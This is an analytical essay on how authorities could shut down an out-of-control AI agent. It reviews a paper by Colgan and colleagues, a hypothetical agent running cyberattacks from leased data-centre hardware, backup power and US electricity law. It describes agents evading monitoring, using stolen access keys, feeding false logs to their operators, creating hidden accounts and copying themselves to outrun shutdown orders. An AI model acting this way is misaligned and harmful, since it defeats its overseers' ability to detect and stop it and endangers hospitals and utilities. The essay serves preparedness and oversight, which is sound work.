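OpenAI's July agents got past the first two levels by going unnoticed and using stolen access keys. There is less evidence that the third level failed, because nobody has reported that the agents ran copies of their own model on Hugging Face's servers.

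Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which the first five levels could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to, because the system is acting on its own. The system may be compromised, with its own credentials and monitoring turned against it. People may also fail to agree in time that they have lost control.

If each of these independently had a one in ten chance of happening, all four would happen together in only one in 10,000 emergencies. The paper warns against taking reassurance from this kind of calculation, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. That warning is right for a system working against its operators, but it applies less to agents like OpenAI's, which mostly seemed to be pushing too hard to finish a task and had little reason to arrange all four.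 An agent that switches off its monitor to get a job done can still cause the first level to fail.

### An agent on leased computers

Officials might quickly disregard the law in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Colgan and colleagues therefore chose a less extreme scenario, in which a moderately capable system runs on hardware that officials can identify.

A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model for private use and modifies it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space or computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out.

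The times below are rough estimates, and each starts when somebody decides to act.

The firm could switch the agent off in minutes, but the agent has been sending it false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The firm would probably first learn of the problem from a victim, weeks late, and would have to believe the victim over its own records.

**The cloud provider** could, within minutes, cancel each account it knew about. But the agent has created others under the firm's verified billing arrangement, and there is no complete list of them.

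The developer might be able to stop its own service in seconds, as OpenAI says its central halt system can. But in this case the licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much. The Secretary could order the developer to stop an agent it could not control, and the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it.

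The data centre operator has the best chance of stopping the system. It could turn off one customer's machines within minutes and leave the others running. An operator warned that a customer's agent was attacking hospitals would have good reason to help, though it might fear a lawsuit if the warning proved false. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by giving legal protection to operators that disconnect a customer in good faith at an official's request. If the operator refused, a court order might take a day in an emergency, and much longer if the operator fought it.

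Each network company could cut a connection in minutes, but officials would have to reach all of them. That could take days, especially if some doubted that they had to comply.

Once the utility accepted that it had the authority, it could disconnect the building within about an hour. This would also cut off grid power to the other tenants, and the agent would probably keep running on backup power.

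The scenario is a good reason to prepare data centre operators, but a weaker reason to give public bodies the authority to disconnect buildings from the grid. An operator that cooperates can switch off the machines and the generators without the utility's help. If the operator refuses, the generators will keep the machines running after the grid connection is cut.

### A race against copying

All of this assumes that the agent cannot quickly set itself up somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move before anyone detects it and issues an order.

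Suppose an agent needs 72 hours to copy itself and start work on other computers, and officials notice the attempt after 12 hours. Getting a court order takes 24 hours and the operator takes one more hour to comply, so the agent stops at hour 37, with 35 hours to spare. If the operator refuses and the utility cuts the power instead, which also takes an hour, generators with 48 hours of fuel keep the agent running until hour 85, 13 hours after it has started work elsewhere.

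An agent that needed only one hour to move would escape in both cases. Officials can therefore gain time by making agents slower to move as well as by acting faster themselves. In their RAND report, Somani and colleagues recommend, among other measures, stronger security for model weights. An agent that cannot copy its weights cannot take its own model with it, though it might still leave simpler software behind or use somebody else's model.

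### Finding the machines

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

An agent is harder to locate than the data centre where its developer trained the model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous. Investigators may also see an attack without knowing whose agent is behind it, as Hugging Face did in July.

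Officials may also have to find more than one building. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. If an agent were running at five sites and officials had a 90% chance of stopping it in time at each, independently of the others, their chance of stopping it at all five would be about 59%.

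### When data centres left the grid

Backup power is the best documented of these obstacles. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. This can happen on a large scale in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

In the summer of 2024, 60 data centres there suddenly left the grid and switched to their own generators, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). A standard safety mechanism had disconnected them to protect their equipment from changes in voltage. The drop in demand left too much electricity on the grid, and the grid operator PJM and the local utility had to reduce output from power plants to avoid blackouts across the region.

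A larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026, when a fault on a transmission line caused many data centres to switch to backup power at once. PJM lost 3.8 gigawatts of demand, its largest loss of this kind, according to Howland's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026). The disturbance reached as far as Chicago, and the grid recovered in about ten minutes, according to *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site TechNews.

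Both events were accidents, and in both the backup systems worked as intended. A deliberate cut would trigger the same systems. Disconnecting a whole cluster at once could also destabilise the grid, but a single site is a much smaller problem. A data centre drawing 200 megawatts would account for about 5% of the demand that PJM lost in July.

PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon. Such rules should make accidental disconnections rarer, but they would not shorten the time a data centre could run after being deliberately disconnected.

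Some data centres may hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one research firm is tracking 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Developers may never build all of it. In July 2026, one small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators instead. To stop a site like that, officials would have to shut off both the turbines and the generators, neither of which belongs to a utility.

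### What the law allows

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the emergency rules in US electricity law were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial building, or a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Department emergency powers over electricity. But Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the department has generally used them to let power stations run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. Cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing would be almost the opposite use, and a utility might reasonably want a court to approve it first.

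Utilities sometimes cut off customers to protect the grid, so the practical means of disconnection exist. Quartz reports that clusters of data centres increase the risk of such cuts for nearby homes and businesses. But protecting the grid does not justify a cut here, because the grid may be working perfectly while an agent attacks a hospital.

If companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. They call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". An order against the data centre operator would make most sense, because the operator can usually turn off the backup supply as well. An order against the utility alone would leave the backup generators running.

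The paper covers only US domestic authority, so its legal conclusions do not apply in Britain or the EU. It also leaves out international coordination, although an agent that can use computers abroad could evade an American shutdown order. Within those limits, it fairly criticizes current proposals for neglecting how anyone would carry out a shutdown.

### Preparing before an emergency

According to Gruetzemacher, research on loss of control has focused almost entirely on prevention and neglected how to respond once prevention fails. Somani and colleagues treat loss of control as an emergency to prepare for, like a flood or an epidemic. For the agent on leased computers, their approach would mean settling four things in advance.

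The first is detection. The firm's own logs were false, so officials would need information the agent could not alter, such as the data centre's records of network traffic or reports from victims. They would also need to collect victims' reports in one place, because a single hospital might see only an odd consulting invoice, but someone comparing reports from 20 hospitals could recognise an attack.

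Setting thresholds in advance would help officials agree in time. In the earlier example, officials who won a court order had 35 hours to spare. They would have only 11 if they first spent 24 hours arguing about whether they had lost control. A threshold could avoid that argument by relying on checkable facts, for example that an agent has entered a hospital's systems without permission and its operator cannot account for what it is doing.

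The lines of command for a shutdown have to reach well below the cabinet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to recommend a US response to an AI crisis. The exercise is a sensible way to practise the decision, but carrying it out depends on people who would not be in that room. The night manager of a data centre, for example, would need to know whether a caller demanding a shutdown worked for the government. Without a way to check, a criminal could take a hospital's computers offline with a phone call. AI agents have the same problem when they cannot verify who is telling them to stop.

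Officials could test all of this in exercises with real equipment. They could ask an operator to cut the main and backup power to a few racks of computers, then record how long it took from the first call until the machines went off and which other customers lost service. Finding out that the only person with the keys is away would do far less harm in a drill than during an attack.

Other governments have begun planning too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a Chinese guide to emergency response for generative AI services. A national standards committee published the guide as a draft in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025. The guide gives companies a procedure to follow, but they would have to practise it to find out whether they could carry it out in time.

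### How the means of stopping change the answer

Whether an AI system is out of control depends partly on how prepared people are to stop it. In one country, a data centre operator that has rehearsed a shutdown might turn off the machines running an agent 20 minutes after the first hospital reports a break-in. In another, officials might spend a week finding the data centre and arguing in court while the same agent breaks into hundreds more organisations.

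The agent has the same goals and abilities in both countries, but under the UN panel's definition, the first country probably has a reliable way to halt it and the second does not. Under the *International AI Safety Report* definition, the first has not lost control, because regaining it was quick and cheap. The second may have, because removing the agent from hundreds of networks could be extremely costly.

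Governments can therefore prevent some losses of control without knowing how to train a safe model. This also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how easily they could stop their systems. An untested off switch is poor evidence of control, so a regulator should ask how long the last drill took and whether it included backup power. Even a fast shutdown would not recover stolen records or make the next agent less likely to break in.

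OpenAI's July agents ran on the company's own network, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. If a customer had been running the same agents on rented machines, under a licence that gave OpenAI no access, stopping them might have taken a court order. The same attack would then have been much closer to a loss of control.
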